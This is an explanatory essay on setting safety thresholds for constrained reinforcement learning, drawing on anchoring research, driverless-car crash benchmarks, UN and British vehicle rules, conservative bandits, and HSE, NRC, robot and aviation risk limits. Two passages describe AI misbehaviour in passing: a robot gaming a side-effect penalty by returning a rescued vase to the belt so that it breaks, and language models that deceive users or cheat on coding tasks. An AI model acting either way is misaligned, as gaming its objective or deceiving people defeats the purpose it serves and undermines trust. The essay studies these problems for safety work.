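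The share affects how safe the robot ends up. In one version of the algorithm, raising it from 75% to 80% increased the proportion of clean episodes on Car Goal from 40% to 62% and cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Researchers therefore still trade safety against reward when they set the share. This approach is more honest, though, because readers are unlikely to mistake a share of 75% for the amount of harm that people have agreed to accept.

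### Anchoring

Even a researcher who doesn't use a formula may look at the default cost before choosing a limit. Psychologists have found that a number people have just seen can pull their later estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known experiment. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

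The basic anchoring result has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, and all four effects were larger than in the original study. Anchoring is less reliable when people state what something is worth to them. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated an experiment on how much people would want to be paid to listen to unpleasant noises, and found a much weaker effect than the original study.

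Legal damages are closer to safety limits, since they require someone to put a number on harm. Chapman and Bornstein (1996), in *The More You Ask For, the More You Get*, gave mock jurors the same injury case with different demands from the plaintiff. The average award was about $1,000 when she asked for $100, about $36,000 when she asked for $20,000, and about $440,000 when she asked for $5 million. A demand for $1 billion raised the average only slightly more, to about $490,000.

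Irrelevant thresholds can influence experts too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a serious injury. Some first had to rule on a weak motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the legal minimum for a federal court. Those judges awarded about $880,000 on average, compared with about $1.25 million from the others, even though the $75,000 threshold was set for a purpose unrelated to how badly the plaintiff was hurt.

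None of these experiments involved engineers choosing cost budgets, and three differences limit what they can show about that choice. A researcher who computes half of C_u isn't estimating anything, so arithmetic alone explains why the budget depends on the default. The default also helps answer some of a researcher's questions, such as whether a limit will bind, while the wheel's number was irrelevant. And researchers have a practical reason to reuse 25, because it lets them compare their results with earlier ones. Tomilin and colleagues might have been adjusting from an anchor when they tried budgets of 15, 25 and 35, but anyone testing sensitivity around a standard value would pick similar numbers.

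Anchoring is more likely to matter when people judge a limit than when they calculate one. Someone who hears that an unconstrained robot speeds for 960 steps may find a limit of 480 reasonable, when they might otherwise have thought it too high. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same robot and injury data but different figures for how long the robot speeds when unconstrained, then asking each group to set a limit.

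### Baselines in penalties for side effects

Researchers who study side effects have had to address a similar choice openly. A side effect here is damage, such as a broken vase, that a robot causes on the way to its goal because nobody thought to forbid it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward based on how far the world has moved from a baseline, the state used for comparison. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines.

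If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized for every change, including those it didn't cause. In one example, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi would change the starting state, so the robot has a reason to take it off the belt first.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the robot no longer has to stop people from eating. But suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

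The stepwise inaction baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. A weakness of this baseline is that it gives the robot no reason to close a door it has opened. The robot is penalized for opening the door, but afterwards doing nothing leaves it open.

In all of these cases the robot and the vase are the same, and whether an intact vase counts as harm depends only on the comparison. A default-based threshold instead compares behavior with that of a policy that pursues reward and ignores damage. If the delivery robot has a default of 40 collisions per 1,000 trips and a limit of 20, then operating at that limit prevents 20 collisions compared with its unconstrained version, but causes 20 compared with a robot that stays in the depot.

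Staying in the depot may also be the wrong comparison, since some of the parcels may contain medicine. Krakovna and colleagues could test their baselines against cases where people already agree on what the robot should do, and reject any baseline that rewards breaking the vase. Testing the 50% rule this way would require cases where people had already agreed on how many collisions are acceptable, and anyone who had that number could use it directly as the limit.

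## What changes when the limit comes from human performance?

A limit based on human performance stays the same when the optimizer changes. If human couriers have 4 collisions per 1,000 trips, the delivery robot's limit is 4, whether its unconstrained version has 10 collisions or 40. If the couriers had only 2, the robot couldn't meet the limit, because 3 of its collisions are unavoidable. This would mean that the robot is more dangerous than the people it would replace, whereas an unreachable default-based threshold would only reflect how the threshold was calculated.

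To use a human rate in training, engineers can convert it into a cost budget:

d = ρ · h · e,

where h is the harm people cause per unit of activity, such as a mile of driving, e is the amount of activity in one episode, and ρ is the share of the human rate that the developer allows. With ρ at 1, the system has to be as safe as people are.

A measure of human performance can also serve as an event limit. Adults usually walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so that could be the top speed for a humanoid robot that shares a corridor with people. Safety-Gymnasium's current humanoid limit is almost the same, but only by coincidence, and the earlier version's limit was closer to jogging speed.

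### Building a human benchmark

Researchers have developed this method furthest for driverless cars, because governments already count crashes and miles. They choose a group of people, a type of harm and a measure of exposure, then adjust the human figures to cover the same kind of driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77.

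Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate to account for unreported crashes. American safety officials estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, which implies multiplying the recorded rate by about 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). Without this second correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

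These choices can matter a great deal. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own benchmark for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. They also excluded freeways but used whole urban areas. To deal with under-reporting, they removed minor incidents from Waymo's records and left the human records uncorrected.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues' benchmark | Ratio |
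|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 1.4 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 5.3 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly the whole gap. In San Francisco, the two estimates still differ by a factor of more than three after the correction, probably because Waymo's cars do much of their driving on busy central streets while the urban area includes quiet suburbs. A limit of "as safe as human drivers in San Francisco" could therefore permit 1.27 or 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, depending on the method. Waymo's cars are well below both figures, but a car with a rate of 3 would meet only the higher limit.

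Limits based on human driving are also very small by the standards of reinforcement learning. At Waymo's overall benchmark, the limit for a simulated ten-mile trip is 0.0000377 injury crashes, or one in about 26,500 trips. Even if the policy were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, a batch of 1,000 trips would contain no such crash 69% of the time, leaving almost no crash data for adjusting the multiplier. Engineers would have to train on something more frequent, such as near misses, and then check separately that fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

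### Driverless crash rates

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) compares 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. The study comes from Waymo's own research programme. Its main results, which the British Department for Transport cites in *Automated vehicles* (2026), include 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

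In a more recent check from outside Waymo, Teoh and colleagues studied the period from July 2021 to December 2024, when the company's driverless cars travelled about 50 million miles.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
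| Single-vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or several times higher. Waymo's later data covers over five times the mileage and includes 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark.

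Driverless-car companies have to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, they classed 25 as reportable and 39 as "maybe", and counted both. Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% above the human rate if they had counted all 372 incidents, and 88% below it if they had counted only the 25 clear cases. Including the "maybe" cases was cautious, and counting every scrape would be unfair, but a regulator who relies on such a comparison has to define a crash in advance.

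Empty cars complicate the injury figures because fewer people can be hurt when they crash. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Six of those 31 involved an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the rate had been the same for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, still much lower than the human rate would predict.

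Deaths are too rare to compare on this scale. Human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles of human driving. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

A human-based limit also requires companies to publish their mileage. The study covered crashes by Cruise, Zoox and others, but only Waymo had released the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This can show which kinds of crash are unusually common for a company, but it can't show whether the company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

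### The driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators can avoid waiting for millions of miles by comparing a car with a simulated human in dangerous situations. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres per hour. Such a system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, the regulation offers two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance. When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

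1. The driver perceives a risk once the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds.
4. The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard emergency braking.

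Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the car that cuts in. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver touches the brake, by 5.5 metres while the braking force builds up, and by another 3.9 metres before the speeds match. A collision is therefore preventable only if the gap is more than about 21 metres when the other car starts to cut in. Under the regulation, the automated car must avoid a collision if the gap is 25 metres but not if it is 15, because even a careful person would have crashed at that distance.

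This works like an event limit, and it depends directly on the assumptions about human reactions. In this example, each tenth of a second of reaction time moves the line by one metre. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, note that the regulation gives no sources for its parameter values. They tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded in the cars of American volunteers. In each simulation, they replaced the real driver's braking with the model's response.

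The first model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second, which brakes gently at the first signs of danger and harder if a crash is imminent, generally braked much earlier than the drivers did. Olleja and colleagues consider the first too slow to brake to represent a competent and careful driver and the second overly careful. The sample makes any model look slightly worse because it contains only situations in which a human driver avoided a crash. Even so, the two models set substantially different standards for careful driving, and a manufacturer can take guidance from either.

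On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation still uses human performance as the reference, requiring automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their cars after release, which would reveal a system that passes its tests but does badly on the road.

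### Average, sober or expert

Britain has had to decide which human drivers to compare driverless vehicles with, and it chose careful and competent ones. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as these drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without driverless vehicles. The Department for Transport published draft principles in June 2026. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, a final version is due before Parliament in 2027.

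Law reform bodies had earlier proposed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The department chose the first and describes it as stricter than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In a hypothetical case where impaired drivers cover 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as everyone else, the average crash rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the unimpaired rate. A limit based on unimpaired drivers is 31% lower than one based on all drivers.

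An expert standard would be stricter still. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering one for lane-keeping systems, with a reference driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average reflects how people actually drive, while a stricter group shows how well they could. They consider both comparisons legitimate and used the average because it is easier to calculate. Police records and mileage statistics give an average rate, but nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

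The British draft responds to this difficulty by giving no number. The department considered requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest drivers. It decided that British trials would be too small to give statistically significant evidence in the short to medium term, and that crash rates vary too much between roads. It also noted that collision figures become available only after a car is in use. The draft instead sets out ten principles that describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Under the draft, any comparison with people should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obeying the rules. An examiner can apply such principles, but training an algorithm to meet them requires a number or a test.

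### Is the human rate just another default?

Nobody decided that 4 crashes per million miles was acceptable. That rate results from road design, car design, policing and millions of separate choices about speed and alcohol. The headline of Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) bluntly criticizes the human standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car "safe". The British government doesn't accept the present level either, since it wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on the road by 65% by 2035.

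Human rates reflect what people want as well as what they can do. An earlier IIHS analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes. To prevent the rest, automated cars would have to make safer choices than people do. A car could see perfectly, drive as fast as an impatient commuter, and still stay within a limit based on human performance.

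There is a good reply, though, which is that the human rate describes an alternative people really face. A taxi passenger who doesn't get a driverless car will usually get a human driver. If the driverless car causes no more harm per mile, replacing the human doesn't make people worse off on average. This reply doesn't work for the 50% rule, because nobody intends to release the unconstrained policy, so being half as harmful as that policy doesn't prevent any actual injuries.

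This argument shows only that the change does no additional harm, not that the present amount is tolerable. It also weakens if driverless cars lead to more driving, because a fleet that crashes at the human rate adds crashes with every extra mile. A fleet with a rate 68% lower could drive about three times as far before it had as many crashes as the human drivers it replaced. The average can also hide a transfer of risk between groups, for example if passengers become safer and cyclists less safe. Under the British draft, developers should therefore avoid disproportionate increases in risk to any group of road users.

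Human baselines also change over time. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in Phoenix rose from 4.42 per million miles in 2021 to 5.55 in 2024. A limit equal to the current human rate would have loosened by 26% in three years without any decision by a regulator. In San Francisco, the rate fell from 2.55 in 2022 to 2.03 in 2024, which would have tightened the limit by 20%.

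Better cars also change the baseline. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Using the newer-car drivers as the reference group would tighten the limit by the same amount.

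Regulators can freeze a human baseline, just as they can freeze an unconstrained run, but the frozen limit will become too lenient if roads get safer. If the human rate of serious injuries fell by 65%, a car that only met the old rate would cause nearly three times as many serious injuries per mile as the typical driver. Updating the baseline avoids this, provided the limit can only become stricter. Drift in a human baseline is also harder to exploit, because a developer has much less influence over how millions of people drive than over its own training run.

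### Using the current system as the reference

A related approach uses whatever system is already in service as the reference, whether that is a person, an older program or a company's existing website. Its best-developed version comes from the theory of bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options and finds out only what the chosen option earns. (The name comes from slot machines, once called one-armed bandits.) *Conservative Bandits* (2016) requires the learner's total reward after every round t to satisfy

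reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · reward the baseline would have earned so far.

Here α is the largest loss relative to the baseline that the owner will accept. In earlier formulas, it was a share of the default cost. In the paper's example, a company tries new versions of its website and sets α at 0.1 so that it never loses more than 10% of the revenue the old site would have earned.

The difference between the two sides of the inequality is the learner's margin for trying new options. Suppose the old website earns 1 unit per round and a new version might earn nothing. Each round with the old site adds 0.1 to this margin, and a failed trial subtracts 0.9, so the learner has to use the old site for nine rounds before it can try the new version once. With α at 0.05, it has to wait 19 rounds. Once trials show that the new version earns a reasonable amount, its worst case improves and the learner can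 use it more often.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much this caution increases regret when the learner receives comparisons between options instead of rewards. Regret is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. One conservative algorithm never broke its limit and had 1.39 times the regret of the unconstrained version. In another experiment, the conservative algorithm had 2.69 times the regret, while the unconstrained one performed below the required level for about its first 190 rounds. Always using the baseline was safe but had 2.47 times the regret of the conservative algorithm, because the learner never found a better option.

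Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because a bad action can leave the system in a state it can't easily recover from. Switching back to an old website restores the old revenue at once, but a robot that has wandered to the edge of a staircase may still be in danger after it returns to its trusted policy. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore recommends extra caution before trying any policy other than the baseline. A related method, safe policy improvement, avoids live trials by learning from records of the old policy. It replaces that policy only when a statistical test gives enough confidence that the new one isn't worse.

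All these methods need a reliable estimate of the baseline's performance. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that companies usually have one, because their current strategy has already produced plenty of data. That is an advantage over human drivers, whose minor crashes go unrecorded, and over an unconstrained policy, which has no record outside the simulator. But the constraint protects reward, so a website that makes money by misleading its customers would be a valid baseline. To limit harm, a developer has to apply the inequality to cost instead, as in J_C(π) ≤ (1 + α) · J_C(π_b), where π_b is the policy now in service. This still permits whatever harm that policy already does. The second aim of the British Act is stricter in one respect, because it requires road safety to improve.

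### When people are a poor comparison

Developers test language models for misconduct such as deceiving a user or cheating on a programming task. People do these things too, but no public body records how often, whereas police record car crashes. To measure a human rate, a researcher would have to give people the same tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat and a similar chance of being caught. The result would depend heavily on whether the participants were students, paid freelancers or professionals with a reputation to protect, just as driving limits depend on whether they are based on average or careful drivers.

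The human rate might also be one that nobody wants to copy. If a fifth of freelancers cheat when they think nobody is checking, that doesn't mean their clients accept cheating in a fifth of jobs. Workers can choose not to cheat, whereas even careful drivers sometimes crash. For deliberate misconduct, the equivalent of the careful and competent driver may therefore have a rate close to zero.

A limit based on the human error rate per conversation also doesn't account for whether a model's conversations replace human ones or add to them. Suppose a doctor gives dangerous advice in one consultation in 10,000, and a language model does so equally often. A model that has ten million medical conversations a day gives dangerous advice 1,000 times a day. If those conversations replace consultations with doctors, harm hasn't increased. If the users would otherwise have asked nobody, all 1,000 cases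 are new, although some of the good advice is new as well.

Some harms have no close human counterpart, such as a thousand cars failing together because they run the same flawed software. Human drivers make mostly separate mistakes. If each of a thousand drivers independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail, and it is practically impossible for all of them to fail together. A fleet of a thousand cars with a shared flaw that makes them all fail on 1% of days also has ten failures a day on average, but the failures happen a thousand at a time. An expected-cost limit based on human drivers would treat the drivers and the fleet as equally safe.

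## What changes when the limit comes from regulation?

A limit from regulation stays put when engineers switch to a stronger optimizer, as a limit based on human performance does. It also usually comes with a public argument for the number. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published an unusually full account of such arguments. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts them into three kinds:

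- rights, which lead to a maximum risk that nobody should have to bear, whatever the benefits to others;
- costs and benefits, which lead to a comparison between the price of a safety measure and the harm it prevents;
- technology, which leads to a demand for the best control measures available.

HSE thinks none of these works everywhere on its own. For example, weighing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, and a strict technology rule would make furniture factories adopt the clean rooms used for making medicines.

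### A tolerable risk to one person

HSE combines the three arguments in a set of bands for a person's yearly risk of death.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable for workers, with rare exceptions |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable for members of the public |
| From there down to 1 in a million | Tolerable if kept as low as reasonably practicable |
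| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

The bands grew out of a debate about nuclear power. On the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, HSE published the first version of its tolerability document in 1988, comparing nuclear risks with others that people face. One in a million is far below the annual risk of dying from any cause, which HSE puts at 1 in 100 when averaged over a lifetime. The upper limit for workers is much less strict. Risktec's figures imply that a person would reach it with 116 hang-gliding flights or 200 scuba dives in a year.

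HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in a group combining farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the pressure to improve comes from the requirement to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. HSE applies this requirement partly by assigning a monetary value to preventing harm, which in 2001 was about £1 million for one death.

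Suppose a machine guard would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. It would prevent 0.003 deaths a year, which is worth £3,000 at £1 million per death prevented. HSE can favour safety by letting an employer refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The employer would then still have to install a guard that cost somewhat more than £3,000 a year.

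This price plays the role of the multiplier λ, but the regulator sets a minimum for it, and the amount of harm then depends on how cheaply employers can reduce that harm. With a cost budget, developers fix the amount of harm and training finds λ.

An average risk can also look acceptable when the risk to some people isn't. The risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or poisoning averaged about 1 in 1.5 million a year across Britain, which is within the lowest risk band. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk.

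### A share of the risk people already face

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the dangers of ordinary life. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces the process from the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 to the final policy in 1986. The commission held workshops, proposed numbers in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years. The resulting policy has two numerical objectives:

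- For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* calculates the limit for prompt deaths as 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year for people within a mile of the site. That is one in two million, or a thousandth of an accidental death rate of 5 in 10,000.

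The formula is d = αB, where B is the background risk from road crashes, falls and other accidents, and α is 0.001. A more dangerous reactor design doesn't raise B, so it doesn't loosen the limit. Under the fraction rule, d = αC_u, a limit of half the default would be looser for the more dangerous design.

The share also has a stated purpose, which is that a plant's neighbours should bear "no significant additional risk". That purpose doesn't determine the exact figure, and many industry commenters wanted 1% instead. A rise in other accidents would also loosen the limit. And the total risk from several sources can grow even if each stays within a small share. If ten companies ran robot fleets in one city, each adding 0.1% of the background risk, together they would add 1%.

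These objectives are less legally strict than they sound. According to the NRC, the policy statement was not a regulation, but it influenced how the agency decides whether to require safety improvements at existing plants.

### What the body can withstand

Robot standards contain limits based on the human body. The best-known is a speed of 250 millimetres per second, less than a fifth of normal walking pace. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* (2026) lists it as the maximum for the "reduced speed" function in ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robot installations. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the American workplace-safety regulator OSHA, explains that when a technician stands inside the fenced area to program a robot, the robot should move slowly enough for a person to avoid dangerous contact. OSHA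 (1987) had already quoted the same figure from a 1986 American standard.

The speed limit doesn't apply to every robot that works near people. Robots may move faster if sensors stop them before contact, or if any contact would be gentle enough. One engineer describes unfenced robots running at 650 to 700 millimetres per second in *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, a thread on a robot manufacturer's forum. A safety engineer had checked the force of collisions with a gauge, and in one case the gripper was padded.

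For robots that may touch people, the limits are on force and pressure, and contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. These limits first appeared in the specification ISO/TS 15066, most of which is now part of ISO 10218-2. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the specification lists limits for 29 places on the body. Some came from an experiment that pressed a blunt-edged metal block against 100 people. The rest were estimates from earlier literature, and the specification treats them as preliminary.

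Behrens and colleagues tested 112 people to get better numbers. They swung a weighted pendulum into each person's body, usually 0.05 metres per second faster each time, until the person reported slight pain. To test pinching, they used a hand-cranked device that pressed harder until the person released it. They left out the neck muscle because doctors thought a blow there could damage vital nerves.

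A simplified collision model from the same study shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The peak force is roughly

F ≈ v · √(m · k),

where v is the speed, m is the moving mass and k is the stiffness of the body part. The highest permitted speed is therefore F_max/√(m · k). A robot arm with an effective mass of 16 kilograms has to move at half the speed of one with a mass of 4 kilograms to cause the same force. A limit of half the unconstrained top speed ignores the mass of the arm and the part of the body it might hit.

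A limit based on pain still requires a decision about whose pain thresholds to use. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* follows ISO/TS 15066 in using the third quartile of measurements as the representative value. Three quarters of the measured thresholds are at or below that value, so contact at that limit would cause slight pain in most of the tests. The pain thresholds in that study were also lower than the specification's limits. Behrens and colleagues found differences between men and women in some parts of the body, and their statistical model can calculate a limit for any percentile of a mixed workforce.

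ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and assumes that the people inside are working adults. A delivery robot on a pavement, where it may meet children and frail people, would need limits from elsewhere.

### A failure rate

Aircraft regulators limit how often equipment may fail. Under American and European rules for large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which official guidance interprets as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from:

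1. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that, so the total for all system failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. The guidance assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gives each an equal share of 10⁻⁹.

The guidance calls the figure of 100 arbitrary. But unlike a limit set at half of a default, the calculation starts with a total for the whole aircraft and divides it among the sources of danger, so one badly designed part can't get a larger allowance. The trial version of the NRC's policy also included a failure rate, under which a large-scale core melt should normally occur less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation.

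### When regulation is relative too

The aviation number is ultimately based on the record of earlier aircraft. Other rules explicitly require a comparison with existing systems. European railway standard EN 50126 describes a French principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. A new train can therefore be less safe in one respect if it makes up for this in another.

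The NRC also set a goal that nuclear power's risk to society be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity. Its advisory committee had suggested a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. This was the low end of the estimated 10 to 200 deaths caused by pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount of electricity.

HSE's limit for major industrial accidents has a similar origin. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament.

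Technology rules compare a system with the best that others can do. European permits for large industrial plants normally limit emissions to levels the best available techniques can achieve. Britain's older system for hazardous substances at work was similar. If experts couldn't identify a safe level of exposure, or employers couldn't reasonably achieve it, HSE's advisers recommended a level good practice could reach.

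A technology rule sets its limit relative to the best available technique, whose cost is close to C_min, the lowest achievable. A default-based threshold starts from the opposite end of the range, at C_u, the cost when nobody tries to prevent harm. A technology rule therefore gets stricter as safety technology improves, while a default-based threshold often gets looser as the optimizer gets stronger. The French railway rule uses a reference somewhere in between, a service that passengers already use.

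Technology rules share one weakness with half of the default. What engineers can achieve doesn't show that the remaining harm is acceptable. Even the best available technique may still be dangerous, so HSE also sets an upper limit on risk.

### From a yearly risk to a cost budget

Engineers can convert an official limit into a cost budget much as they would a human crash rate:

d = s · (L/H) · t.

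L is the yearly limit, H is the number of hours a person is exposed per year, s is the share of the limit allotted to this system, and t is the length of an episode in hours.

Take a robot arm beside which a worker spends 2,000 hours a year. HSE's upper limit for workers is L = 0.001 deaths a year. The robot shouldn't use all of it, because the worker also faces forklifts, electricity and other dangers. A share of 10% would be in the spirit of a principle the NRC's advisers supported, that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a safety objective. The permitted rate is then

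0.1 × 0.001/2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour.

An episode of 1,000 steps, each a twentieth of a second long, lasts 50 seconds, or 0.0139 hours. The safety limit is then about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per episode, or one death in 1.4 billion episodes. This is the highest risk HSE would tolerate, so a responsible employer would aim much lower.

The budget also has to match how training adds up danger over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights on 1,000 steps sum to about 100, so if the danger is the same at every step, the discounted budget must be a tenth of the undiscounted one. An engineer who forgets to make this adjustment would permit ten times the intended rate.

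As with injury crashes, engineers would have to train on something more frequent, such as collisions. If one collision in 10,000 were fatal, the budget would be about 7 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per episode, or one every 144,000 episodes. Meeting the official limit would then depend on an accurate estimate of how often collisions are fatal. If the true figure were one in 1,000, a robot that used its full collision budget would cause ten times as many deaths as intended.

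### A limit on the average and a limit on each event

The conversion works for yearly risks because they are averages, but not for a limit on contact force. That limit applies to every contact, and an average would let gentle touches offset a dangerous blow.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how much the difference matters. They used Safety-Gymnasium's CarGoal1 task, in which a car-like robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with the customary budget of 25. Some policies had to keep their average cost within the budget. Others had to satisfy

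E[max(0, C − 25)] ≤ 0,

where C is the total cost of an episode. An episode with a cost of 10 adds nothing to this average and one with a cost of 40 adds 15, so safe episodes can't make up for dangerous ones. Taken literally, practically no episode may exceed 25, although the training method allows a small tolerance. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained each kind of policy either for this budget alone or for a range of budgets.

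| What the limit applies to | Trained for | Return | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | One budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | A range | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over 25 | One budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess over 25 | A range | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

Both policies with a limit on average cost met it, but their cost exceeded 25 in about a third of episodes. In the second row, those episodes had an average cost of 46, and the rest about 12. For policies trained on a range of budgets, changing the constraint cut the share of such episodes from 36.4% to 9.4% and reduced the return by only 2%. For policies trained on one budget, it nearly eliminated them but reduced the return by 18%.

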